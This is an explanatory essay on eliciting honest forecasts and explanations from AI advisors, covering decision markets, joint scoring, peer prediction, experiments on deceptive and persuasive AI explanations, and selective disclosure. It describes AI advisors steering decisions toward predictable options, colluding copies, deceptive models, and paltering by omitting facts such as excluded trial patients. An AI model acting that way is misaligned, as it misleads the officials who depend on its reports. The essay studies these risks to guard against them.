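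These prices can badly mislead a ministry even if every trader is honest and well informed. Suppose the ministry runs an emergency flu program in 90% of severe winters and 10% of mild ones. Half of all winters are severe, and traders must bet before anyone outside the ministry knows which kind is coming.

| Winter | Chance of many deaths with the program | Chance of many deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
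| Severe | 40% | 60% |
| Mild | 5% | 10% |
| Price in the decision market | 36.5% | 15% |

The program saves lives in both kinds of winter. Yet the correct price of "many deaths" is more than twice as high with the program as without it, because the program usually runs in severe winters. A ministry that took these prices as a measure of the program's effect would abandon it.

The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that conditional bets measure how likely an outcome is once people observe a decision, which may differ from how likely the decision makes it. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a forum post, gives the example of bets on a nuclear attack on the United States if Hillary Clinton became president. In this example, whether Kim Jong-Un still rules North Korea affects both the election and the risk of attack, so the two are correlated even though neither causes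 the other.

Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, points out that prices conditional on a random decision don't have this problem. If the ministry decided by coin toss whether to use the flu program, the prices would be 22.5% with it and 35% without it, and the difference would be the program's true average effect. But the ministry would then have to leave people unprotected in half of the severe winters. It could toss the coin only occasionally and run the bets only then. Fewer people would die, but traders would have less reason to take part.

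The problem also shrinks if traders know everything the ministry will base its decision on. Once everybody knows the winter is severe, the prices are 40% and 60%, which reflects the program's actual benefit. The ministry can ensure this most simply by acting on the prices alone, but then traders can profit by steering its decision.

Chen and colleagues work through a case in which a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever has the better forecast. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader knows that the figure for solar should be 1/3. If it corrects that figure and stops, the company invests in wind and refunds all the bets on solar, so the trader earns nothing. If it also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company invests in solar. The trader then earns an expected 2/9 of a point for its accurate forecast about solar,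 and nobody tests its lie about wind.

The lie works only if the trader is the last to trade. If someone later restored the figure for wind to 2/5, the company would choose wind, and the trader would owe that person 0.32 points on average. A closing time that traders can't predict would make the lie riskier. But if nobody else knows much about wind, keeping the market open longer won't lead anyone to correct the lie.

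### Scoring rivals against each other

Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result rules out a reliable fix for one advisor but does not apply to two. Hudson scores each advisor by its accuracy score minus its rivals' average score, so these differences always add up to zero. For each option, the ministry believes whichever advisor is more optimistic and then takes the option that looks best.

In the rare-disease example, a lone advisor gained by reporting 4% instead of the true 70% for the good treatment, because the ministry then funded the bad one, which had a 5% chance of success. With two advisors, an easily predicted result helps both equally, so the benefit cancels out. If both report 4%, each scores zero. If one reports 70% instead, the ministry funds the good treatment, and the honest advisor gains 0.4356 points while the other loses the same amount. Each therefore has a reason to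 abandon the shared lie, and in every equilibrium the ministry funds the good treatment and learns its true chance of success.

Hudson also proves that no other kind of scoring that treats all outcomes alike can achieve this. Advisors are therefore unlikely to acquire the right incentives by accident. Competing for customers, for example, wouldn't provide them. If there are many options, the ministry can keep splitting the list in half and asking which half would lead to the better result, so a thousand options take about ten comparisons.

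In Hudson's experiments, small neural networks forecast the results of eight options for a simulated decision-maker. A network trained to maximize only its own score learned to steer the decision-maker toward predictable options. Its forecasts became more accurate for the chosen options but less accurate across all the options, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Networks trained against a copy of themselves didn't develop this behavior, and the same training largely removed it from a network that already had it.

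The proofs assume that the advisors have the same information. Hudson shows that averaging two forecasts is safe in that case, but it can fail if one advisor knows nothing and always says 50%. The informed advisor then earns more when the ministry funds the treatment for which its rival's forecast is less accurate. It earns only 0.04 points if the ministry funds the good treatment, because 50% is not far from 70%, but 0.2025 if the ministry funds the bad one. By reporting 4% for the good treatment, it lowers that treatment's average to 27%, below the bad treatment's 27.5%, so the ministry funds the bad one.

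Using two copies of one model would equalize their information but make collusion easier. Suppose both copies have their own goals that favor funding the bad treatment, and both report a 95% chance of success. Under joint scoring, each scores zero, the same as if both had been honest. Under the ordinary Brier score, a lone advisor telling this lie would have an expected loss of about 0.86 instead of 0.21. Joint scoring relies on each advisor's incentive to undercut its partner, which is worth 0.81 points here. That incentive may have no effect on two copies that expect each other to reason identically.

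### Questions nobody can check

The methods described so far can only score a report once the outcome is known. The ministry may never learn the answer to some questions, such as whether a trial was well conducted. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which scores each report by how well it predicts someone else's report.

Suppose half of all trials are sound, and two AI reviewers each judge a trial correctly 80% of the time, making their errors independently. A reviewer that finds a trial sound should expect the other to agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A reviewer that finds it flawed should expect the other to say "sound" with probability 32%. The ministry converts each report into the matching forecast and computes its Brier score, using the other reviewer's report as the outcome. If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer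 that finds the trial sound expects a loss of 0.2176 if it says so and 0.3472 if it lies.

However, the scheme rewards agreement, and the easiest way to agree is to give the same answer whatever the trial shows. If both always say "sound" without reading the trial, each has given a 68% chance to something certain and loses only 0.1024, which is less than they would lose by reading it.

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh suggested fixing this by rewarding reviewers for agreeing about the same trial and subtracting how often their answers agree across different trials. Reviewers who always say "sound" agree every time on both measures, so they score zero. Honest reviewers agree 68% of the time on the same trial and 50% across different trials, so they score 0.18. But if both reviewers say "sound" only when the trial report has an even number of pages, they always agree about the same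 trial and agree half the time across different ones, so they score 0.5. Human reviewers would have to arrange this in advance, whereas two models with similar training might fall into something like it because they share a bias about how good trials are written up.

The ministry also had to know how often reviewers are right. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) avoids this requirement by asking everyone for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of reviewers say that the heart drug harms patients with weak kidneys, although the average prediction was 20%. Their answer scores ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69, while the answer of the other 60% scores ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29. The method can therefore favor a well-informed minority, since people who know an unpopular truth often know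 that few others believe it.

Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium when many respondents start from the same assumptions, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher expected score for the answers themselves. But respondents can all give the same empty answer and predict that everyone will, which scores ln(1/1) = 0. A hundred copies of one model might also score zero without coordinating, whether they are right or wrong, because each can predict the others' answers and so no answer is more common than predicted.

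Tests on language models have been more encouraging than this suggests. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction, which scores a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. Earlier training had made a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) deceptive. Training it with this score as the reward restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the model computing the reward had only 135 million parameters. Models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceivers five to twenty times their size, while peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew. As with the two reviewers, though, honesty is in theory the best response when the other models are honest, and advisors with a common aim may all be dishonest.

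A related method has a single model label a set of questions so that each label is easy to predict from the others. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) adds a check for logical consistency, because giving every question the same label would otherwise score very well. With that check, training on the model's own labels worked as well as training on correct ones in tests of truthfulness and mathematics. The method failed when the researchers tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. Nothing led the model to that standard, and its labels matched it no better than chance.

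## What an explanation adds to a bare verdict

Most of the schemes so far try to reward the advisor for accuracy. In the economic models, the ministry draws the right conclusion from whatever it hears, but real officials may not. A minister who reads "yes, because patients who took the drug died less often" may react differently than to a bare "yes", even if the advisor is wrong both times. Several research teams have tested this by giving people AI advice in different forms and recording what people do when the advice is wrong.

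Researchers use "reliance" to mean how often people follow an AI's advice. High reliance is good when the AI is right and bad when it is wrong, so a single figure doesn't show how well people tell good advice from bad. An official who approves every drug the advisor recommends relies on it completely and never catches a mistake. It is more useful to measure separately how often people agree with the AI when it is right and how often they reject its wrong answer and choose the right one, which is called error recovery.

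### False verdicts on news headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of deliberately false advice. Their 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. Some participants saw only this verdict, while others also saw reasons written by GPT-3, a language model now several generations old. Everyone received a mixture of honest and false verdicts.

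The regression implies these average ratings after the advice:

| Headline | Honest verdict | Honest verdict with reasons | False verdict | False verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Belief in false headlines was 0.71 points higher after a bare false verdict than after a bare honest one, and adding reasons to the false verdict raised belief by another 0.25 points. The regression coefficient for the added effect of reasons is 0.32 because it also includes the 0.07 points by which reasons lowered belief when added to an honest verdict.

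For true headlines, Danry and colleagues report coefficients of −1.72 for the bare false verdict and a further −0.72 for the reasons. These are interaction terms, which measure how much the effect on true headlines differs from the effect on false ones, not the total change in belief. Adding back the 0.71 effect on false headlines shows that a bare false verdict lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01 points. Reasons lowered it by another 0.25, the same amount by which they raised belief in false headlines.

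The bare verdict therefore caused most of the harm, about three quarters of the total for false headlines and four fifths for true ones. Banning explanations would have prevented only the rest. These figures measure harm relative to receiving an honest verdict, not relative to receiving no verdict.

In a parallel test with trivia statements, adding reasons to the verdict made no significant difference. A bare false verdict raised belief in false statements by 1.19 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.38. Perhaps people had few prior opinions about the trivia, so they had little motive to resist the verdict.

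Participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no less affected by false explanations. Those who called themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading false reasons for it. But self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of expertise, and a ministry's cardiologists might do better. Trust in AI made people more vulnerable to bare false verdicts, but it didn't significantly change how much false reasons added to the effect.

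Some of GPT-3's explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict wouldn't follow from the reasons even if they were true. An example for the heart drug would be "it works because its manufacturer has sold heart drugs for forty years". Invalid explanations raised belief in false headlines by about 0.35 points less than valid ones. Validity made no significant difference for true headlines. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper describes an analysis of only the explained verdicts, but its table lists all 11,780 ratings.

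Readers can notice a gap in an argument without knowing anything about its subject. That gives them some protection against a careless liar, but a more skilled one can argue validly from a false premise.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the AI's errors were ordinary mistakes. The researchers compared several formats on visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options, and on logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. Each participant answered ten questions, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

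| Task and format | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, verdict only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

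On the puzzles, people who read explanations recovered from the fewest errors, 13 of 80, and those who saw a probability for each of the eight options recovered from the most, 30 of 80. But each format had only 20 participants, and the differences among the formats weren't statistically significant.

The formats also differed in their puzzles and AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, wrote the explanations, while a network specialized for such puzzles supplied the probabilities. Some of the gap may come from differences in how obvious the two systems' mistakes were.

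Overall accuracy can hide such a difference, because more agreement with right answers offsets less recovery from wrong ones. If the rates in the table are real and wouldn't change with the AI's accuracy, explanations would lead to better decisions than probabilities when the AI is right more than about 72% of the time, and worse decisions below that. A ministry might therefore prefer explanations from an excellent advisor but probabilities from one it suspects.

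The ministry can also feed numbers into a fixed rule, which is another advantage. Cohen and colleagues tried accepting the AI's answer whenever its top probability was more than ten percentage points above the next, and otherwise keeping the participant's answer. Applied to the same 20 people's responses, this rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with the 60.5% they managed themselves. Nobody has tried the rule on a new group, and a dishonest advisor could easily exploit it by reporting a wide gap.

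An earlier experiment with 27 students measured the effects of the verdict and the explanation separately. The students first solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation or an image highlighting the parts that had influenced the AI. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the verdict and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the verdict but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

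The LSAT results went the other way, and here the differences were significant. People who read explanations by OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to score above the AI's own 60%, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, while readers of a puzzle explanation have to translate the words back into shapes. GPT-5 also often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so readers got little warning from the numbers.

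The instructions to the two models differed in another way that may matter more. Claude had to explain only the answer it considered best, while GPT-5 had to comment briefly on every option. GPT-5's readers could therefore compare its comments on the option it chose with those on the others. The researchers caution that their tasks, models and explanations all differed at once, so they can't attribute the results to any one of these differences.

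### More agreement without better decisions

A forecast about a person or a drug is harder to check than a logic question. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult's income was above a certain level. They saw a short table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that was right about 70% of the time. Some also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

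None of the explanations significantly changed how often people were right. People followed the AI more when it gave explanations, but the increase was statistically significant only for neutral ones. When the researchers looked at right and wrong predictions separately, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, they found that reliance had risen for both, and that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling which predictions to reject.

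The neutral explanations had the clearest effect. The extremely persuasive ones, which included exaggerated and manipulative language, seem to have put some readers off. Plain, reasonable prose was enough to produce the extra reliance in this experiment, so a rule against flattery and overstatement would not have prevented it. About 31% of people in the bare-prediction and neutral groups were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% in the two persuasive groups, but that difference could be due to chance.

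*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with 308 people and factual questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation to a right answer raised agreement from 67.2% to 78.2%, and adding one to a wrong answer raised it from 78.2% to 82.8%. Without explanations, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that mislead intuition. Explanations also made people far less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, whether or not the answer was right.

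That last effect could be the most damaging one for a ministry. An official who gets a bare "yes" on the heart drug knows that something is missing and may call the trial's statisticians, whereas three sensible paragraphs may make the official feel that the question is settled.

### What the reader can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. This would account for why explanations helped so much on the LSAT and so little elsewhere. For example, someone told only that a maze has a way out must either trust the AI or solve the maze, but someone shown the path can check it by tracing it, whether or not the AI found its answer that way.

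A reader can confirm every fact in an explanation of why a student will probably fail and still not know whether the prediction is right. For example, it may be true and relevant that the student has missed many classes, but plenty of students who miss classes pass. Fok and Weld call one common problem "plausible but wrong", where the AI gives a believable reason for a bad answer.

The paper reviews experiments on 29 tasks to find cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. They did so in the five tasks where explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In the other 24, there was no clear case where explanations produced that result. The pair did better in three of these, but also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. This is a strong pattern, but the explanations were classified as verifiable or not after the results of the experiments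 were known.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tests the idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the path it drew went through a wall.

In the small and medium mazes, showing the path didn't change how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to how people weigh effort. People can trust the AI without effort, solve the problem themselves, or check the explanation, and they check only if it saves enough work to be worthwhile. Solving a small maze takes hardly longer than checking the path. Written directions such as "left,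 up, right" helped less than a drawn path because they took more effort to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid more for right ones.

An explanation can therefore be useless even when it is checkable, because the people relying on it may not have time to check it. If the ministry has forty applications to review in a week, nobody will recompute the survival figures for each one, however clearly the advisor sets them out.

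What the reader needs to check also depends on the question. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the reader must decide which has the shortest route. A path to the recommended exit proves only that this exit is reachable. To check the recommendation, the reader also needs the shortest paths to the other two. The LSAT explanations covered every option, like the full set of paths, while the puzzle explanations resembled the single path. This suggests that a ministry choosing among drugs should ask for the case for each drug, not only the recommended one.

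A related idea is to ask for arguments both for and against a single answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates AI answers to science and mathematics problems that most of the graduates couldn't solve. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Format | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
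| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The two-sided format led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the bare answer did. A summary of the AI's working had the same effects, but they were smaller (people accepted 66.0% of right answers and 51.0% of wrong ones). Each format had only 25 participants and about a hundred judgments of wrong answers, so the drop in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% with the bare answer to 46.9% with the two-sided format, is about seven judgments and could easily be chance. One AI wrote both sides, unlike a debate in which two AIs argue before a judge.

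Palod and colleagues also asked readers whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Readers found 83% of the one-sided explanations helpful, compared with 56.5% of the AI's actual working. Yet a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterward, to justify an answer it had been given. People's sense that they understand an answer is evidently a poor guide to whether they know how it was reached.

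Kim and colleagues found two features of explanations that did help readers catch mistakes, one of which was self-contradiction. For example, when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the AI answered yes, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction like this, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planned which ones would, so something else about those three questions may have contributed to the difference.

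The other feature was links to sources. With links and no explanation, people accepted 68.2% of wrong answers, ten percentage points fewer than with the bare answer. With both, the figure rose to 76.9%. Links also help only the people who click on them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate lies

The experiments on puzzles, LSAT questions and predictions about people all used AI systems that were trying to answer correctly. Marusich and colleagues say they did not test deceptive explanations. The results apply to an honest but mistaken advisor, and it would be risky to extend them to one whose goal is to get the heart drug approved.

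When an advisor makes an honest mistake, its explanation often contains visible flaws, such as a skipped step or figures that don't support the conclusion, because nobody has tried to hide them. Readers of the LSAT explanations may have recovered from so many errors partly because GPT-5 wrote openly about the options it had rejected. An advisor deliberately steering readers toward a wrong answer would make its comments on the right one less convincing.

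ChatGPT produced the contradictions in the South America example when Kim and colleagues asked it to explain why the wrong answer was correct. They hadn't told it to leave out evidence against that answer, and an AI trying to deceive people would have omitted the populations.

The direct evidence on deliberate deception is less encouraging. Danry and colleagues found that false reasons made false verdicts on headlines more convincing. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that people trusted wrong answers with deliberately misleading explanations almost as much as right answers with honest ones. Researchers chose the lies in both studies, and an AI system that had learned from experience which explanations its readers accept might mislead them considerably more effectively.

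Mazes are a partial exception, because any path a liar draws to the wrong exit must cross a wall. The reader can find the crossing by tracing the path, without knowing anything about the advisor's motives, though the liar can put it in the most tangled corner, where the reader may not look. Requiring an explanation that can be checked like a proof makes lying harder, while requiring one that only has to sound plausible gives a liar more ways to mislead.

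Few questions about drugs have proofs. The ministry can't verify "70%" until patients have taken the drug for three years, but it can verify many of the claims that support the forecast, such as that patients under 75 got nearly all the benefit. It could require the advisor to cite a page of the trial records for every factual claim, and have its statisticians check a random sample. This would make false claims risky for the advisor. However, these checks wouldn't reveal what the advisor had left out. An advisor trying to get the drug approved could cite forty pages accurately and omit the one that lists weak kidneys as a reason for excluding patients from the trial.

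## Free text, conversation and the rule of saying only true things

Free text lets an advisor omit facts, choose which ones come first, decide how much space each one gets and set the tone, none of which it can do with a bare verdict. In a conversation, it can also tailor each reply to the official's last message.

Suppose the trial records support twenty findings about the heart drug, and the advisor's report has room for five. The advisor can choose and order five findings in 1,860,480 ways, which is almost 21 bits before it chooses any wording. If a randomly drawn report would do harm one time in a million, the counting bound already offers no guarantee. Order matters because people stop reading. If a report mentions the excluded patients on page nine, a minister who reads only the first two pages won't learn about them, even though the report is complete.

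### What conversation adds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models. Each model was instructed to persuade people of a given position on a political issue, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points, or 41%, further than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

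The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of back-and-forth, because a conversation averaging seven turns would normally contain much more text than a 200-word message. The amount of information seems to matter a lot. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across all the conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. Giving the model personal information about the listener added only 0.4 points, and appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

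Experiments on personal advice also suggest that manipulative tactics may add little to an AI's influence. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions with an AI. In emotional dilemmas, 42.3% of decisions shifted to a harmful option when the AI had a hidden aim, compared with 12.8% when it was neutral. The figure was about the same (41.5%) when the AI with a hidden aim was also given established psychological tactics. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to 1,035 advice conversations. The scores didn't track how far people's beliefs had moved. A filter that removed flattery and pressure from an advisor's reports might therefore leave most of the advisor's influence intact.

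A limit on length has a larger effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with champion debaters, and in one condition held the AI to the debaters' pace. Its replies shrank from 294 words to 55, and it took about 92 seconds over each instead of less than one. The number of checkable claims fell by two thirds, from about 37 per conversation to 12, but the persuasive effect fell by less than a third (4.2 points, from roughly 14 to 10). The AI was still as persuasive as debaters who had practiced against it. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, either could be responsible for the drop.

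The effects faded with time. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The fading would come too late to help a ministry that approved the drug the week after reading the report.

People in these conversations could hardly tell when claims were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. In the 2025 experiments, methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, and 78% of the time otherwise. But telling another model to fabricate information didn't make it significantly more persuasive, so Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the inaccuracy is mostly a by-product.

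### Telling a persuader to be accurate

If people can't spot false claims, an obvious restriction is to let the advisor say only true things. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested a mild version of this rule. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. In the first two studies they let the model invent evidence, and in the third they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

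| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to lie | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard, free to lie | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.55 | −10.98 | 5.9% |

Changes are in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the instruction mostly weakened the side that was wrong.

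Part of the improvement came from conversations in which GPT-4o didn't try to promote the theory. This happened in 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to promote one accurately. It often argued against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was between seven and eight points, or 64% of the standard model's. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall drop in effect largely to the cases where GPT-4o didn't comply, but by their own figures those cases account for slightly less than half of it.

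GPT-4o had no stake in the theories and readily stopped arguing for them, but an advisor that aimed to get the heart drug approved would keep arguing for it. For an advisor with aims of this kind, the instruction would reduce the effect by about a third at best, compared with nearly two thirds in the table.

The instruction to say only true things might not even do that, because nothing enforced it. GPT-4o judged for itself what was true, and about one claim in seventeen was still false. A dishonest advisor could ignore the instruction. The researchers present it as a proof of concept and don't claim that it would stop a determined actor.

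Safeguards built in during training can be stronger. In the fourth study, GPT-5.2 had permission to invent evidence but argued for the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief in it fell by 14 points. Three models from other companies mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest effect of the three, although only 40.7% of its claims were false, compared with more than 80% for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a persuader evidently doesn't need to lie as much as possible to be effective.

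An enforced rule would use a separate system to check every claim and block the false ones before anyone read them. Costello and colleagues used a model with web access to score claims after the conversations. A ministry could run such a checker on its advisor's drafts, though a web search can't confirm what an unpublished trial record contains. If the checker blocked everything it couldn't confirm, the ministry would lose some of the most useful parts of the report.

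### Misleading with facts that pass the check

Even a perfectly enforced rule of saying only true things would leave room for paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Costello and colleagues describe how a persuader can do this by emphasizing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or placing true claims side by side so that they imply something false. Among the conversations in which GPT-4o was told to be accurate, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about five points, no less than the average.

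The advisor could write that the heart drug trial recorded no harm to any patient with weak kidneys. A fact-checker would pass that sentence, because the trial included no such patients.

After the conspiracy conversations, a second AI told participants that the first had misled them and rebutted its false claims. In the first two studies, this reduced belief in the conspiracy to below its initial level. When every claim is true, a corrector has no false claims to rebut and has to supply the missing context instead.

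The ministry might use other AI systems to read the advisor's reports, but true statements mislead them too. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, had AI systems select true fragments of news and arrange them as posts to suggest a rumor that the fragments didn't establish. In one example, the posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the scene as the *Charlie Hebdo* attack began, and later reported his death. An AI reader concluded that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths. Across 1,090 rumors, twelve of fourteen models accepted the suggested conclusion more than 65% of the time. Acceptance stayed above 50% even when five readers decided by majority vote.

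The arrangement of the posts contributed to this. Readers accepted 77% of rumors about the *Charlie Hebdo* attack when several AI systems wrote, ordered and revised the posts, but only 26.8% when a single AI did the job with one prompt. Removing only the step that ordered the posts also reduced acceptance. In *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) tested nine models and found that a true but misleading hint lowered accuracy on factual questions by 25% on average.

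Hu and colleagues also tested a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the conclusion the posts seem to promote, and warns the reader if none does. This made readers' decisions more accurate by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. A ministry could do something similar by requiring the advisor to state each conclusion it wants officials to draw, with the evidence for it. The advisor would then need a source for "The drug is safe for patients with weak kidneys", and no such source exists. It could still leave that conclusion unstated and hope that officials reach it themselves.

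### Why silence can give the advisor away

Economists have an argument that a truth-only rule should work much better than this. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analyzed a seller who can withhold evidence but, unlike the sender in cheap talk, can't fabricate it. They showed that a sufficiently skeptical buyer can force the seller to reveal everything.

Suppose the advisor knows how well the drug works in patients with weak kidneys, on a scale from 0 to 100, and can prove it. The ministry initially considers every value equally likely, and the advisor wants the ministry's estimate to be as high as possible.

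If the advisor says nothing, the ministry might assume the average, 50. But an advisor that knew the value was above 50 would have proved it, so silence must mean the value is below 50, with an average of 25. An advisor with a value between 25 and 50 would then do better to prove it too, which lowers the average for silence to 12.5. This reasoning repeats until the ministry treats silence as proof of the worst possible value. The advisor therefore discloses the value, however bad it is. Economists call this unraveling.

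This process stops early if the advisor might have nothing to disclose. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that no data on these patients exist, and only the advisor knows whether they do. The advisor can then hide any value below 33. It stays silent half the time. In half of those cases it has no data, and the average value is 50. In the other half it is hiding a value below 33, and the average is about 17. The ministry's best estimate after silence is therefore 33, so an advisor with a lower value gains by saying nothing. Even a 1% chance that no data exist lets the advisor hide any value below 9.

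The ministry also has to know whether the advisor wants the drug approved or rejected. Otherwise, it can't tell whether silence conceals bad news or good. The advisor must also be able to disclose the data without burden or restriction, so unraveling can fail if the advisor can plausibly say that the data are confidential or would take up too much of the report.

Finally, officials have to be suspicious enough of what an advisor leaves out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders in a laboratory version of the game disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and that many receivers weren't skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose either one or two attributes. With two, they revealed more bad news because they expected receivers to be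 suspicious if they disclosed only one, but receivers were no more suspicious. An advisor could exploit this by volunteering the results by age group and saying nothing about kidneys.

### More evidence than the report can hold

Unraveling also requires enough room to disclose everything. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the customer doesn't know how many other charts the salesman could have shown.

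*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a sender who has *N* true pieces of evidence and can show at most *K* of them. In equilibrium, the sender shows the *K* most favorable ones. If *K* stays fixed while *N* grows, the amount the receiver can learn eventually falls to zero.

Suppose the ministry thinks the drug has a 50% chance of working. Each analysis of the trial data has a 60% chance of looking favorable if the drug works and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The advisor is allowed to show only one analysis, and it shows a favorable one if it has any.

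| Analyses the advisor can choose from | Chance of having a favorable one, drug works | Chance of having a favorable one, drug doesn't work | Correct belief after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 64% | 56.8% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 92.2% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 99.4% | 50.1% |

An official who forgets that the advisor chose the analysis will believe 60% in every row.

In Farina and colleagues' experiment, *K* was 1 or 3, and *N* was equal to *K*, 10 or 50. Receivers became more skeptical as *N* rose, but they remained too optimistic in every version. A minority of senders behaved better than the theory predicts, holding back their most favorable evidence when they knew the truth was bad. This made messages more informative on average.

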